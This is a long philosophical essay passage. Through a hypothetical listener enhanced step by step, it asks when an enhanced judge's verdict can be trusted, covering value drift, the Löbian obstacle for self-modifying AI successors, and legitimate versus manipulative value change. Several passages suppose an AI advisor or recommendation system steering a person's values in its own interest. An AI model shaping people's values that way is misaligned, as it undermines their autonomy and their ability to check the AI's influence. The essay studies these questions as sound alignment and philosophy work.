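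None of this shows whether the new beliefs are true. People who moved further from physicalism also tended to report greater improvements in well-being, but a false belief can be comforting. The study does suggest that if everyone at the clinic adores the music, Mara should form her first opinion of it somewhere else.

Psychedelics, however, are a poor model of a larger memory. They may give a person an experience she could not have had otherwise, but no lasting ability to check more evidence. An enhanced Mara could go back to the score and find out whether she had heard what she thought she heard.

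### Sidney Bradford's new sense

Sidney Bradford gained a sense that everyone around him already had. He lost his sight at ten months and was 52 when surgeons gave him corneal grafts, on 9 December 1958 and 1 January 1959. Gregory and Wallace, the psychologists who called him S.B. in *Recovery from Early Blindness* (1963), first met him some weeks later and found him cheerful and confident.

He could see much more than they had expected, mostly where touch had prepared him. He read a clock on the wall at once, because he had always told the time by feeling the hands of a watch with no glass. He recognised capital letters, which his school for the blind had taught him from blocks, but not small letters, which the school had not taught him. When he first saw his surgeon's face, he saw a blur and took it for a face only because a voice came from it. He could not interpret facial expressions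 or a photograph in a magazine. Looking down from a window 30 or 40 feet up, he thought he could safely lower himself to the ground by his hands.

Six months after the operation, Gregory and Wallace found him dispirited. He could recognise friends across a pub and cross roads with some confidence, but he found the world rather drab and sometimes did not bother to turn on the light at night. He noticed more and more blemishes in paint and wood. When he was blind he had been proud of what he could do, but now it seemed paltry to him compared with what sighted people did. Gregory and Wallace felt that he had lost more than he had gained. He died in August 1960.

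Gregory and Wallace say that psychological crises like Bradford's were common in the earlier cases. One eighteenth-century patient told her father that she would rather be blind again if her unease at new sights lasted. But Bradford was also ill and in pain for months, his workmates teased him for being unable to read, and his wife believed that cruelty he had suffered years before had contributed to his poor health. We cannot tell how happy he would have been if he had gained his sight at twenty, with good health and kinder colleagues.

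His case makes it likely that new equipment alone would not be enough for Mara. Even if surgeons could give her a memory large enough for two hundred voices, she might have to learn to use it, starting from the four she knows. Adding a few voices at a time would probably be easier, because she could connect each new one to something familiar. She should also be prepared for her old pleasures and accomplishments to mean less to her.

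Bradford's disappointment does not persuade sighted people that sight is worth little, because they know what he was missing when he looked at a face. If the first person to hear all two hundred voices calls the music drab, nobody will be able to tell whether she needs more practice or the AI was wrong.

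## If every step is approved, is the final judge approved?

Suppose surgeons and teachers could take Mara from hearing four voices to hearing two hundred in small steps, with time to learn after each one. The original Mara would only have to assess her next self, who would hear slightly more than she does, and never someone who hears vastly more.

The argument for accepting the last Mara's verdict runs as follows:

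1. At each stage, the person can tell whether the next stage would be a better judge, and she takes the step only if it would.
2. Approval carries over. If one stage has good reason to trust the next, and the next has good reason to trust the one after, then the first has good reason to trust the third, and so on along the chain.
3. The losses of value continuity stay small in total. Value continuity is the degree to which a later stage's values descend from an earlier stage's, and resemble them, in the right way.
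4. So the original person should accept the final judge's verdict.

The argument needs the third premise because a better judge of music may still judge by someone else's standards. The last Mara might hear every voice but no longer care about anything the original Mara cares about.

### How can a weaker judge assess a stronger one?

People can often recognise a better judge without following the judge's reasons, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. A poor chess player, for example, can count the games she loses to a grandmaster. Suppose some volunteers have already taken the step from four voices to five. Mara can play them unfamiliar passages once each, ask what the fifth voice did, and check their answers against the scores. If they are right 95 times out of 100 and she is right 60 times, they hear more than she does.

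Explanations help too. A volunteer could play Mara the fifth voice together with the third, point out that one answers the other, and then add the remaining voices. Mara might hear the connection at once, although she would never have found it herself. This works best when the gap between the two listeners is small. Someone who follows two hundred voices could show much of what she hears to a listener who follows a hundred and eighty, but not to Mara.

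A track record covers only what the weaker judge can check, so she has to assume that the stronger judge is just as reliable about everything else. That is a modest assumption if the step adds one more voice of a familiar kind. It is a much bigger one if the step adds a new feeling, because Mara could not test the volunteers on a feeling she has never had. The score can't show whether a passage is beautiful either, just as the key in Hume's cask couldn't show whether the wine was good. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for what the next Mara hears, but much less safe for how well she judges its worth.

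### The Löbian obstacle

Researchers who study self-modifying AI have met a precise version of this problem. The LessWrong page *tiling agents* describes a chain much like Armstrong's, in which similar or slightly better agents follow one another like tiles across a floor. The question is how the first agent could trust its descendants to keep goals like its own. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) tried to model agents that would approve the construction of such descendants. Their simplest model ran into a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

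Imagine a cautious robot that reasons by proof from a fixed set of axioms, T. It acts only when it has proved from T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, but finds proofs faster. The robot can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, or it would gain nothing by building it. It needs a general argument:

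- The successor will do something only if it has proved from T that doing it is safe.
- If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
- So everything the successor does will be safe.

The second line looks harmless, but the robot cannot prove it in general. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem applies to any such system that can express ordinary arithmetic:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

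In other words, T can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements it can prove anyway.

Suppose T proves □P → P, and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So the assumption that P is false leads to a contradiction, and T therefore proves P.

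This means the robot can vouch for the successor's proof that an action is safe only if T already proves the action is safe, so it cannot give the successor general approval. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, provided T can prove those axioms sound. But that successor could then approve only a successor with still weaker axioms, and each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

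The theorem doesn't apply directly to Mara, who has no fixed axioms and doesn't need certainty. Some critics doubt that it matters much even for AI, because programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs although no method works for all of them. But Mara may be tempted into an analogous mistake. She may reason that the next Mara will use her standards on more voices, that her standards are sound, and that the next Mara will therefore be a sound judge. Her only support for the second claim is her own judgment. If her standards have a flaw, she will probably approve a successor who has it too.

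In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. They count an earlier agent as trusting a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later one. They also want results that hold even when the earlier agent cannot predict what the later one will do, which is Mara's situation.

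They sketch proofs for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action one would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation one was in. In the simplest case, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. Any plan that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, the counterpart does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent settles everything in one calculation in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision.

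An agent that decides one action at a time has to trust its later decisions, and it can get stuck with a worse outcome if it doesn't. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that whenever a whole plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that plan also looks at least as good to the agent. They admit that this is unsatisfying, and say the agent's trust in itself then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

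All these results also hold the agent's goal fixed, so the measure of outcomes stays the same even if the agent later knows more. But a step might change what Mara cares about as well as what she can hear.

### Gandhi's pills

Scott Alexander's blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) shows what can happen if the goal changes. In it, Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he does not want people to die. But he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity.

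The offer stays open after each pill. On reflection, the original Gandhi might take five pills, because he is sure that a Gandhi with 95% of his pacifism would still pursue his ideals. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth, and he cares a little less about pacifism and is comfortable with going down to 90%. If every Gandhi accepts a successor up to five points less pacifist than himself, twenty such approvals take his pacifism from 100% to zero, at which point he has a hundred million dollars and is killing everyone in sight.

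Nobody deceives Gandhi, and every approval is correct by the standards of the Gandhi who gives it. Yet the original Gandhi would have rejected even the second successor. Similarly, each strip on a paint chart can look the same colour as its neighbours even though the first strip is white and the last is black. The second premise is therefore false for approvals that depend on the approver's values, if those values can change.

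It does better for approvals that depend only on facts. If Mara has good evidence that the next Mara hears accurately, and knows that the next Mara will have equally good evidence about the one after, she has some reason to trust them both. But the reason gets weaker with distance. Suppose Mara's chain has 42 steps, like her series of delegates. If each approval is 99% likely to be right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 42 are right is 0.99⁴², or about 66%. The true figure could be higher, because a later Mara might notice and undo an earlier mistake, or because the mistakes might share a cause and so tend to occur together.

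Mara takes each step in order to judge better, whereas Gandhi's pills teach him nothing and he takes them for money. If the pills had made him wiser, he might have noticed where they were leading. But a step can improve a person's hearing and shift her values at the same time, and new pleasures could tempt Mara much as money tempts Gandhi. Alexander also gives an example that involves no payment. He means to stop playing a computer game at midnight, decides that ten more minutes will make no difference, decides the same at 12:10, and is still playing at sunrise. He concludes that slippery slopes exist wherever a policy affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later ones. By this test, Mara should worry most about steps that make her more eager to take further ones.

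Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to commit to a limit before he takes the first pill. He could swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit works by overruling the 95% Gandhi, who would rather set it at 90%. A limit on the number of steps would be little use to Mara, since it would stop her long before she reached two hundred voices. She would need to protect her values instead, for example by ruling out any step that would make her indifferent to her sister.

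Mara could also demand more before she approves a step. Gandhi can foresee that the 95% Gandhi will go on taking pills, so he could refuse to become him. Mara might likewise approve a step only if she trusts the next Mara to choose the following step well, and to choose someone who will also choose well, and so on. Her approval would then extend to the final judge, and the series of delegates that Christiano and colleagues propose depends on something like this. But the original Mara would have to assess the whole chain before taking the first step, and she wanted a chain because she could not do that.

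### Do small losses add up?

Even if each step changes a person's values slightly, the total change may remain small. An invented model illustrates when this would happen. In it, a person's values are a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each dimension stands for something she could care about, and the direction shows how much she cares about each thing relative to the others. The similarity of two people's values is the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

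Suppose each step turns Mara's values by 2 degrees. Neighbouring stages then have a similarity of cos 2°, or 0.9994, and would hardly notice any difference. After 45 steps, the result depends on which way the turns go:

all in the same direction: cos(45 × 2°) = cos 90° = 0

each in a random direction: (cos 2°)⁴⁵ ≈ 0.97 on average

In the second case, each step multiplies the expected similarity to the original by cos 2°. The sideways part of a random turn is as likely to point back towards the original values as away from them, so it cancels out on average. The typical distance from the start therefore grows only with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 13 degrees after 45 steps.

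The difference is much greater over longer chains. If every step turns in the same direction, similarity falls to one half after 30 steps, and after 90 the final judge wants the opposite of what the original person wanted. If the turns are random, the average similarity takes about 1,140 steps to fall to one half.

Even a slight bias causes trouble after enough steps. Suppose the 2-degree turns are random, but each step also adds a fifth of a degree in one constant direction. After 45 steps, the average similarity is still 0.96. After 450 steps, it is zero, but it would be 0.76 without the bias.

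Value drift is a change in a person's values across the steps that she did not intend at earlier stages and would not have accepted then. It becomes systematic when something pushes her values in the same direction at each step. Gandhi's drift is entirely systematic because he keeps taking the same pill. In Mara's chain, the push could come from an AI that advises her at every step and has a stake in the verdict, or from a drug that makes her a little more patient with dull music each time she uses it. It could also come from her own choices if she likes the music slightly more after each step and picks the next step partly for that reason, since each change then makes another in the same direction more likely. Mistakes by unconnected teachers are more likely to cancel out.

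Comparing each stage with the one before cannot reveal a systematic drift, because the similarity is 0.9994 whether the turns all go the same way or are random. Comparing the tenth stage with the original would be more informative, since the expected similarity is 0.94 for turns in the same direction and 0.99 for random ones.

The model leaves out a lot, and a high overall similarity can hide a serious loss. Suppose Mara cares equally about fifty things, one of which is her sister. If she stops caring about her sister and nothing else changes, the similarity is √(49/50), or about 0.99. That is higher than the 0.97 that sounded reassuring, but the original Mara might reject the whole chain because of this one change.

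### Who checks the approvals?

The last Mara could look back over the chain and declare every step a good one, but this would be little evidence that they were. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why in a 2021 essay about theories of value that, like Lewis's, appeal to what a person would value under ideal conditions. He objects to picking out the right way of idealising a person by requiring that the resulting person would choose it, because such approval comes too easily. A person will tend to approve of the process that gave her her values because it led her to pursue them. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

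The chain argument uses a better test, in which each Mara must approve the next step before it changes her. Brainwashing in a single step would fail this test, because the original person would refuse it. But Gandhi's pills pass, because he approves each one before he takes it.

Carlsmith sees no natural place to stop adding checks. Suppose we define what is valuable for you as whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, and we allow a step in their reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. We could instead require a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of copies to check the checkers, since any process might contain a mistake that a longer one would have caught. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number. He also imagines an army of ghostly copies of himself who can never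 move, because each is waiting for a supervisor's permission and there is always room for more supervisors.

This is a serious problem for a theory on which the outcome of the process makes something valuable, because its defenders have to say which process counts. Carlsmith says he is not objecting to the more modest aim of finding a process one would trust more than one's present self. Mara can have that aim, and she could stop checking when another round would be more trouble than the mistakes it is likely to catch. But extra copies of Mara would share most of her blind spots, so a sister or a rival musician would probably be more useful than another copy.

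In an online comment replying to Carlsmith, Christiano agreed that appealing to an idealised self does not work as a definition of what is good. But he thinks it is a useful guide when people are badly placed to work out what is good themselves, for instance because they are busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another. Like Carlsmith, he does not want to accept just any process that approves of itself, and he hopes to avoid this with "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The early steps would fix the most obvious problems with our situation, such as the risk of extinction or some kinds of destructive conflict. People in that safer position could often work out how to improve themselves further better than we can now. Carlsmith thought this a reasonable version of idealisation to defer to.

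Christiano does not claim that the method goes very far by itself. After a few steps have dealt with the urgent problems, he expects hard questions about which kinds of improvement are best, and eventually about what is valuable. He also concedes that even apparently simple steps depend on values, because a person has conflicting desires and ways of being, and different improvements may strengthen different ones. This is easier to see in groups, where an early change can fundamentally alter the balance of power.

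Mara's first step might be to give up a tiring job so that she can listen with a clear head. Every later Mara would probably approve. But if she saw her friends at work, the step is less neutral than it sounds, because it favours the Mara who loves difficult music over the one who loves company. Her studious side would then have more influence on whether she approves the next step. In the compass model, the first turn would have made a second turn in the same direction more likely.

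Baby steps therefore support the first premise most. They let each Mara test her successor on things she can nearly hear herself, so the original Mara could have fairly good reason to expect that the last one hears the music accurately. They don't give her equally good reason to expect that the last Mara judges it by values like her own. For that she would need some evidence of how her values had changed over the whole chain.

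### How large should a step be?

Even if smaller steps are easier to assess, they are not necessarily safer, because they require more approvals. If each step added 1% more voices instead of 10%, Mara would need 394 steps instead of 42.

Suppose again that she wrongly approves 1% of the larger steps. Her chance of getting all 42 right is then about 66%. If steps a tenth the size make her mistakes a tenth as frequent, her chance of getting all 394 right is 67%, which is almost no improvement. If they make her mistakes a hundredth as frequent, her chance is 96%. Shrinking the steps therefore helps only if her error rate per step falls faster than the step size.

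Some mistakes don't depend on the size of the step. Mara may be tired, or may have approved so many steps that she no longer reads the reports. If such mistakes spoil one approval in 200, she has about an 81% chance of making none over 42 steps, but about a 14% chance over 394.

A simple formula combines the two kinds of mistake. Let L be the total distance and s the size of each step, so that there are L/s steps. Let f be the fixed risk of a mistake at any step, and suppose that the risk due to the size of the gap is cs², where c is a constant. The expected number of mistakes is

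(L/s) × (f + cs²) = L(f/s + cs)

which is smallest when s = √(f/c). At that size, the two risks are equal. In practice, Mara should make her steps smaller as long as the gap to the next stage is the more likely cause of a mistake, and stop when carelessness has become just as likely.

She also has limited time. If she lives with each change for a year, 42 steps take 42 years. Spreading those 42 years over 394 steps would leave her about 39 days for each, whereas Sidney Bradford was still struggling to use his new sight after six months.

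Taking more, smaller steps reduces random drift, but not drift in a single direction. If Mara takes 90 steps that each turn her values by 1 degree, instead of 45 that each turn them by 2, random drift leaves her with an average similarity to the original of about 0.99 instead of 0.97. If every turn goes the same way, she still ends up at right angles to the values she started with, and each Mara along the way is even less likely to notice.

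## When is a change in values learning, and when is it replacement?

Steady drift could leave the last Mara with values that the first would hate. But if her values never changed, she could find new things only to suit her old tastes, such as a better fugue. She could not come to care about a new kind of thing, which is what the AI says the two hundred voices offer. Value continuity must therefore permit some change, and Mara needs to know which changes to allow.

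### Two changes that approve of themselves

Carlsmith's 2021 essay describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The book contains no falsehoods or obvious logical errors. It may be a kind of brainwashing, or it may offer a view of life that really is more compelling than hers, which is what she will believe if she reads it.

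He also describes a machine that produces bliss, an example he takes from Carl Shulman. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good, because it gives their brains a very strong reward signal of the same kind they get from travel, good food or romantic love. Someone who now values other things more than pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind too. It might distort her values, or it might show her how good these experiences are for her. Again, she would say afterwards that it had shown her something in either case.

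Her later approval settles neither case, any more than it would for someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips. In terms of probability:

odds of insight after she approves = odds before × P(approves | insight) ÷ P(approves | distortion)

Both probabilities are close to 1 here, so the odds barely change. Her present disapproval is no better as evidence, since an altruist will dislike the thought of becoming an egoist whether or not she would learn something from the change.

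### Judging the process

One way to distinguish learning from replacement is to look at how a change came about instead of what it produced. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change, legitimately or not, and that AI systems increasingly influence them. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes procedures, so a person can acquire a bad value legitimately, just as a fairly elected parliament can pass a bad law.

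Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he hears what a friend hears in the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological coercion to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz but becomes obsessed within weeks when a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between.

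Ammann suggests, only as a starting point, that the main difference is how far each person directed the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. One reader objected that a person might sensibly cross a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann agreed that the objection had merit and that her standard would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She would rather lose such benefits than risk what might happen without the standard.

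Ammann also thinks AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes. An AI that played Mara only what she already liked would keep her values stable, but would stop her from doing what Daniel did.

### Would it have worked with any message?

Carlsmith credits Shulman with a more specific test. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever the content, that counts against it. A speaker or a pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything is a dubious source of values. Mara can apply this test by asking whether her training would also have made her love the fake piece with the shuffled voices.

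Carlsmith gives counterexamples to his friend's test. People grow attached to their home town and family, and would have grown just as attached to others if they had been born elsewhere, but few of us would call that brainwashing. The test can also be too lenient, because some messages may change people's values through their content. The egoist novel passes the test, since a cookery book would not have turned anyone into an egoist.

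The home town example is a weaker objection to the test in Mara's case. You can love your town without thinking it better than other towns, but Mara's verdict is supposed to be evidence of whether the music is good. If her training would have led her to the same verdict about noise, we have no reason to believe it. The test is therefore a good way for Mara to detect crude conditioning, and she should use it for that, but passing it is not enough to show that her values changed through learning.

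### Could she follow the process and resist it?

Philosophers who study autonomy have asked a similar question about desires. Some of them hold that a desire's history matters as well as the person's present state of mind. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an early version of this view from John Christman. On Christman's account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

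- She did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Daniel meets these conditions, and Elsa fails the second. The reader of the egoist novel probably meets them all, since she can pay attention to every page and close the book whenever she likes. The bliss machine is more likely to fail them, because so much pleasure may make it hard to reflect.

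Mele objected that a person can develop a desire autonomously and later lose control of it. His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin in order to study the experience. She later realises the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and decides to end it, but she can't get rid of the desire.

In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) explains that, on Mele's later theory, a person is compelled to have a value if the way she acquired it bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and left her practically unable to shed it. Mele makes an exception if she arranged the bypassing herself, and another if she has, or used to have, attitudes of her own that would support identifying with the new value. Weimer points out that this theory does not explain what is wrong in Alice's case, because she chose her addiction after careful thought.

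Weimer thinks it is too demanding to require that a person always be able to shed her values. When Martin Luther declared that he could do no other, his firmness did not make his convictions any less his own. Mele had earlier proposed a weaker condition, which a person fails only if she rationally judges it best to shed a value and can't. Weimer replies with the case of Beth, another experimental addict. She has the willpower to give up heroin if she decides to, but her addiction stops her from thinking rationally about whether she should.

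Weimer therefore adds a requirement, adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson, that a person remain disposed and able to reconsider a value rationally when unexpected evidence calls for it. Luther would fail this requirement if his commitment to his views left him unable to take in good evidence that a translator had forged the passages behind them.

This requirement is especially useful in Mara's case. Under Mele's first exception, an implant she asked for would not count as compulsion, even if it directly made her love the music. That may be the right answer if we want to know whether the surgeon wronged her. But we could then learn only about the surgeon's skill from her love, not about the music. Weimer's requirement lets us also check what she is like afterwards. If she admires the ninetieth voice's reply and then learns that it is a printing error, she should be able to listen again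 and decide that the passage is worse than she thought.

Openness of this kind is not enough. Weimer describes two people with identical minds, one formed by an ordinary upbringing and the other by a team of brainwashers. They would respond to new evidence the same way, and he thinks only their histories can explain why one is autonomous and the other is not. Christman later replaced his original conditions with a test of whether the person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on how she came to have it. Weimer doubts this helps distinguish the two people, because the brainwashed one would reflect with the mind her brainwashers gave her.

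### Would the earlier Mara have accepted it?

Another approach is to tell the original person how the process works and what it will do to her, and let her decide. But, as *Choosing for Changing Selves I* points out, what we should choose normally depends on what we value, so a choice that changes our values leaves us unsure which values to go by. A person deciding whether to have a child could use the values she has now or the ones she expects to have as a parent. Letting the original person decide gives her current values a veto over the change.

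The veto would have stopped Gandhi from taking all those pills, and it lets the altruist refuse the novel. But it can also block learning. A man who despises his foreign neighbours might refuse to have dinner with them if he knew that he would end up liking them. His refusal should carry little weight if it rests on false beliefs about foreigners. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how real conversations with AI can disempower people. Its rules for classifying conversations likewise do not count a change in someone's values as a distortion if the AI corrected a factual mistake and the change followed naturally.

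The altruist's refusal is harder to dismiss, because the altruist may not be mistaken about any facts. But Alice accepted her addiction in advance, so acceptance doesn't guarantee that a change will go well.

Mara also can't fully understand the result she is supposed to accept. She can know that she will love the music, that training will take up most of her evenings, and that she may lose interest in songs, but not what she will love about the music. She can therefore accept the method and the losses, but not the new value itself. Asking her is still worthwhile. She might say that she is willing to come to love something she doesn't understand, as long as she gets there by listening and still cares about her sister.

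### Does the new value answer to reasons she already had?

Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something is what Callard would call a proleptic reason, and it connects his new love of jazz to the person he was before. Carlsmith's essay has more ordinary examples of people who would change their minds because of something that already mattered to them. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would donate the money instead if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject her feelings if she realised that they came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice.

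By this standard, the same novel might teach one reader and replace another's values. If the altruist has long suspected that she neglects herself, the book may help her see that she was right, but if she has never felt anything like that, it is more likely to have replaced her values.

This criterion can be met too easily, because people have so many conflicting inclinations that a skilful persuader can nearly always find one to work with. Elsa may have joined the cult because she was lonely, but loneliness is a reason to seek company, not to love jazz. Almost everyone likes pleasure and so has some reason to value the bliss machine, but that is a reason to give pleasure some weight, not to put it above everything else. We should ask whether the old reason supports the new value, and whether it supports giving that value so much importance.

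The criterion can also be too strict. If the music is good because of an emotion no human has ever felt, there may be nothing in the original Mara that points towards it. At each stage she could still have some inkling of what she would care about at the next, but a series of small changes could lead her, as the pills led Gandhi, to something the original Mara would detest.

None of the four tests is decisive, but they fail in different cases. The novel passes the test of content and probably Christman's conditions, but not the altruist's veto. Alice had consented, but she could not stop when she found good reason to. A change that passes all four tests is much more likely to be learning than one that passes only the easiest.

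Recent work on AI combines tests in a similar way. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) holds that people's choices are weaker evidence about their welfare the more an AI has shaped their preferences, so it sets stricter requirements as that influence grows. People should endorse the change on reflection and be able to contest and reverse it, the AI's influence should be open, and there should be independent measures of well-being. These safeguards seem sensible, though the novel shows that endorsement is the weakest of them. The rules in *Who's in Charge?* also excuse anything that looks like genuine learning rather than inappropriate adoption of the AI's values. This exception is right, but whoever applies it must already be able to tell learning from inappropriate adoption.

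### Measuring what has changed

Health researchers have had to deal with patients' changing standards for decades, because they ask patients to rate their own lives before and after treatment. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "response shift" to Howard and colleagues' 1979 study of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they said the course had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatic.

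In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three kinds of shift. In recalibration, the person's scale changes. Someone who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after having kidney stones. In reprioritisation, the relative importance of different things changes. A person disabled by a car crash may come to value friendships more than physical fitness. In reconceptualisation, what a person means by a concept changes. After a depression, she may include exhaustion in what she means by mental health.

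These distinctions could keep Mara's friends from misreading her ratings. If she gives a favourite fugue 9 out of 10 before her training and 6 afterwards, she may enjoy it as much as ever but have heard better music since. That would be recalibration, though her friends may think she has stopped loving the fugue. Her values have changed only if she now cares less about what the fugue offers, or means something different by good music.

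Researchers often look for recalibration with a "then-test". After treatment, patients rate their present condition and then rate their condition before treatment again, from memory. Both ratings should use the patient's new standards, so researchers can compare two measures of improvement:

ordinary change = score now − score given before treatment

adjusted change = score now − remembered score

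The difference between the two is the estimated shift.

Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used this method with 171 people who had surgery to rebuild a knee ligament. On a symptom scale where 100 is best, the patients' average rating before the operation was 64.4. Two years later, those who returned rated their knees at 81.5 on average and remembered their condition before surgery as 47.3. Their improvement was therefore about 17 points measured from the original score and 34 measured from the remembered one. The remembered score was more than ten points below the original for 68% of patients and more than ten points above it for 9%. Average shifts on the other scales were smaller, some as low as 3 points.

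Bad memory could produce the same pattern. Marmura and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that in an earlier study, when they showed patients their original scores, the patients tended to explain how their outlook had changed instead of accepting those scores as correct. This is some evidence of a real shift, although people can also invent explanations for a discrepancy once someone points it out. Vanier and colleagues add that people who expect to have improved may remember their starting point as worse than it was. Anyone who had spent years on Mara's training would be likely to do this.

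Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered such questions before and after radiotherapy, typically about six weeks apart. In 102 of 162 answers, patients thinking back to the first interview referred to a different period or described their condition differently. One 78-year-old man described his life before he was diagnosed. Patients did not always use the same standards even when they answered both sets of questions on the same day. They changed what they were comparing themselves with 83 times between the two same-day answers, more than the 70 times between the original answers and those given after treatment.

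The then-test is therefore a weak instrument, but it is not the only evidence for response shift. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies that used various methods. Of these, 130 found some response shift, but it appeared in only 16.3% of the 4,868 instances where researchers looked for it. Typical recalibrations were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and changes in priorities or concepts were usually under 0.15. Either people's priorities are fairly stable even through serious illness, or the methods are not sensitive enough to detect most changes.

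Some other methods would suit Mara better because they rely less on memory. In one, a person names the five areas of life that matter most to her, divides 100 points among them, and repeats the exercise later. A change in the points suggests new priorities, and a change in the areas suggests a new idea of what a good life includes. In another, she describes the best and worst lives she can imagine. Later she describes them again and marks where the old descriptions fall on the new scale. Mara could also write down why she loves the fugue and listen to the same recording after each step.

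These measurements would show that she had come to care more about music and less about company. They could not show whether she had learned or lost something, but she would know from them which change to examine with the other tests.

### Two ways of training Mara

Imagine two versions of Mara who each start with four voices and reach eight after three years. Both love eight-voice music and say that their training opened their ears.

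The first takes weekly lessons from a teacher who has no connection with the AI. She checks what she hears against the score, keeps singing with her friends and once gives up for two months. The second lives at a clinic, where a hidden device stimulates her brain's reward system whenever music in eight voices plays. The staff tell her that boredom shows she is not trying, and discourage her from seeing her sister.

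| Test | Lessons | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Would it have worked with any music? | No. She loves the real pieces and the shuffled ones still bore her. | Yes. She loves both, because the device rewarded both. |
| Could she follow the process and resist it? | Yes. She knew what each exercise was for, and she stopped when she wanted to. | No. She did not know about the device, and the staff treated her doubts as failures. |
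| Can she still reconsider? | Yes. She likes a passage less once she learns that it contains a printing error. | No. She defends the passage and cannot consider that it might be worse. |
| Would the earlier Mara have accepted it? | Yes. She knew how long it would take and that her tastes might change. | No. She would have refused the device and the loss of her sister. |
| Does the new value answer to reasons she already had? | Yes. It grew out of her pleasure in hearing a fourth voice join three. | Hardly. She had liked music before, but that does not explain why it now matters more than anything else. |
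| What do the measurements show? | Music rises from 20 points to 30, and her sister stays at 30. | Music rises from 20 points to 90, and her sister falls from 30 to 0. |

The clinic's failure does not show that music in eight voices is worthless. The Mara in the clinic case may love a piece that deserves it, but she would have loved it even if it did not, so her love is not evidence of the music's worth.

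An implant that Mara chose for herself would be harder to classify. She couldn't follow the operation or stop it halfway, so it would resemble the hanging bridge. But if the implant only enlarged her memory and attention, she could still learn to use them afterwards by listening, and any new love of the music could pass the same tests as a love gained through the lessons. If the implant directly made her love the music, it would fail the test of content even with her full consent.

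The line between learning and replacement is less clear if what she lacks is a feeling, because a new feeling may bring new desires with it. Her surgeons could then give her the ability to have the feeling without linking it to any particular music. If she later had the feeling when she heard the real piece but not the shuffled one, she would have some reason to think she was responding to the music.

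## Is the enhanced judge the same person, and does she have to be?

Suppose every change in Mara's values passes the tests for learning, and after forty-two steps a woman with her name listens to the music's two hundred voices and calls them magnificent. If that woman is no longer Mara, someone else has heard the music and Mara never will. Whether this undermines the verdict depends on why Mara wanted it.

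### Links and chains

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being the same person over time consists mainly in psychological links. Mara is directly linked to an earlier Mara when she remembers this morning's lesson, carries out a plan she made last week or is as stubborn as she was last year. Parfit calls having such links connectedness, and it comes in degrees. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many direct links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

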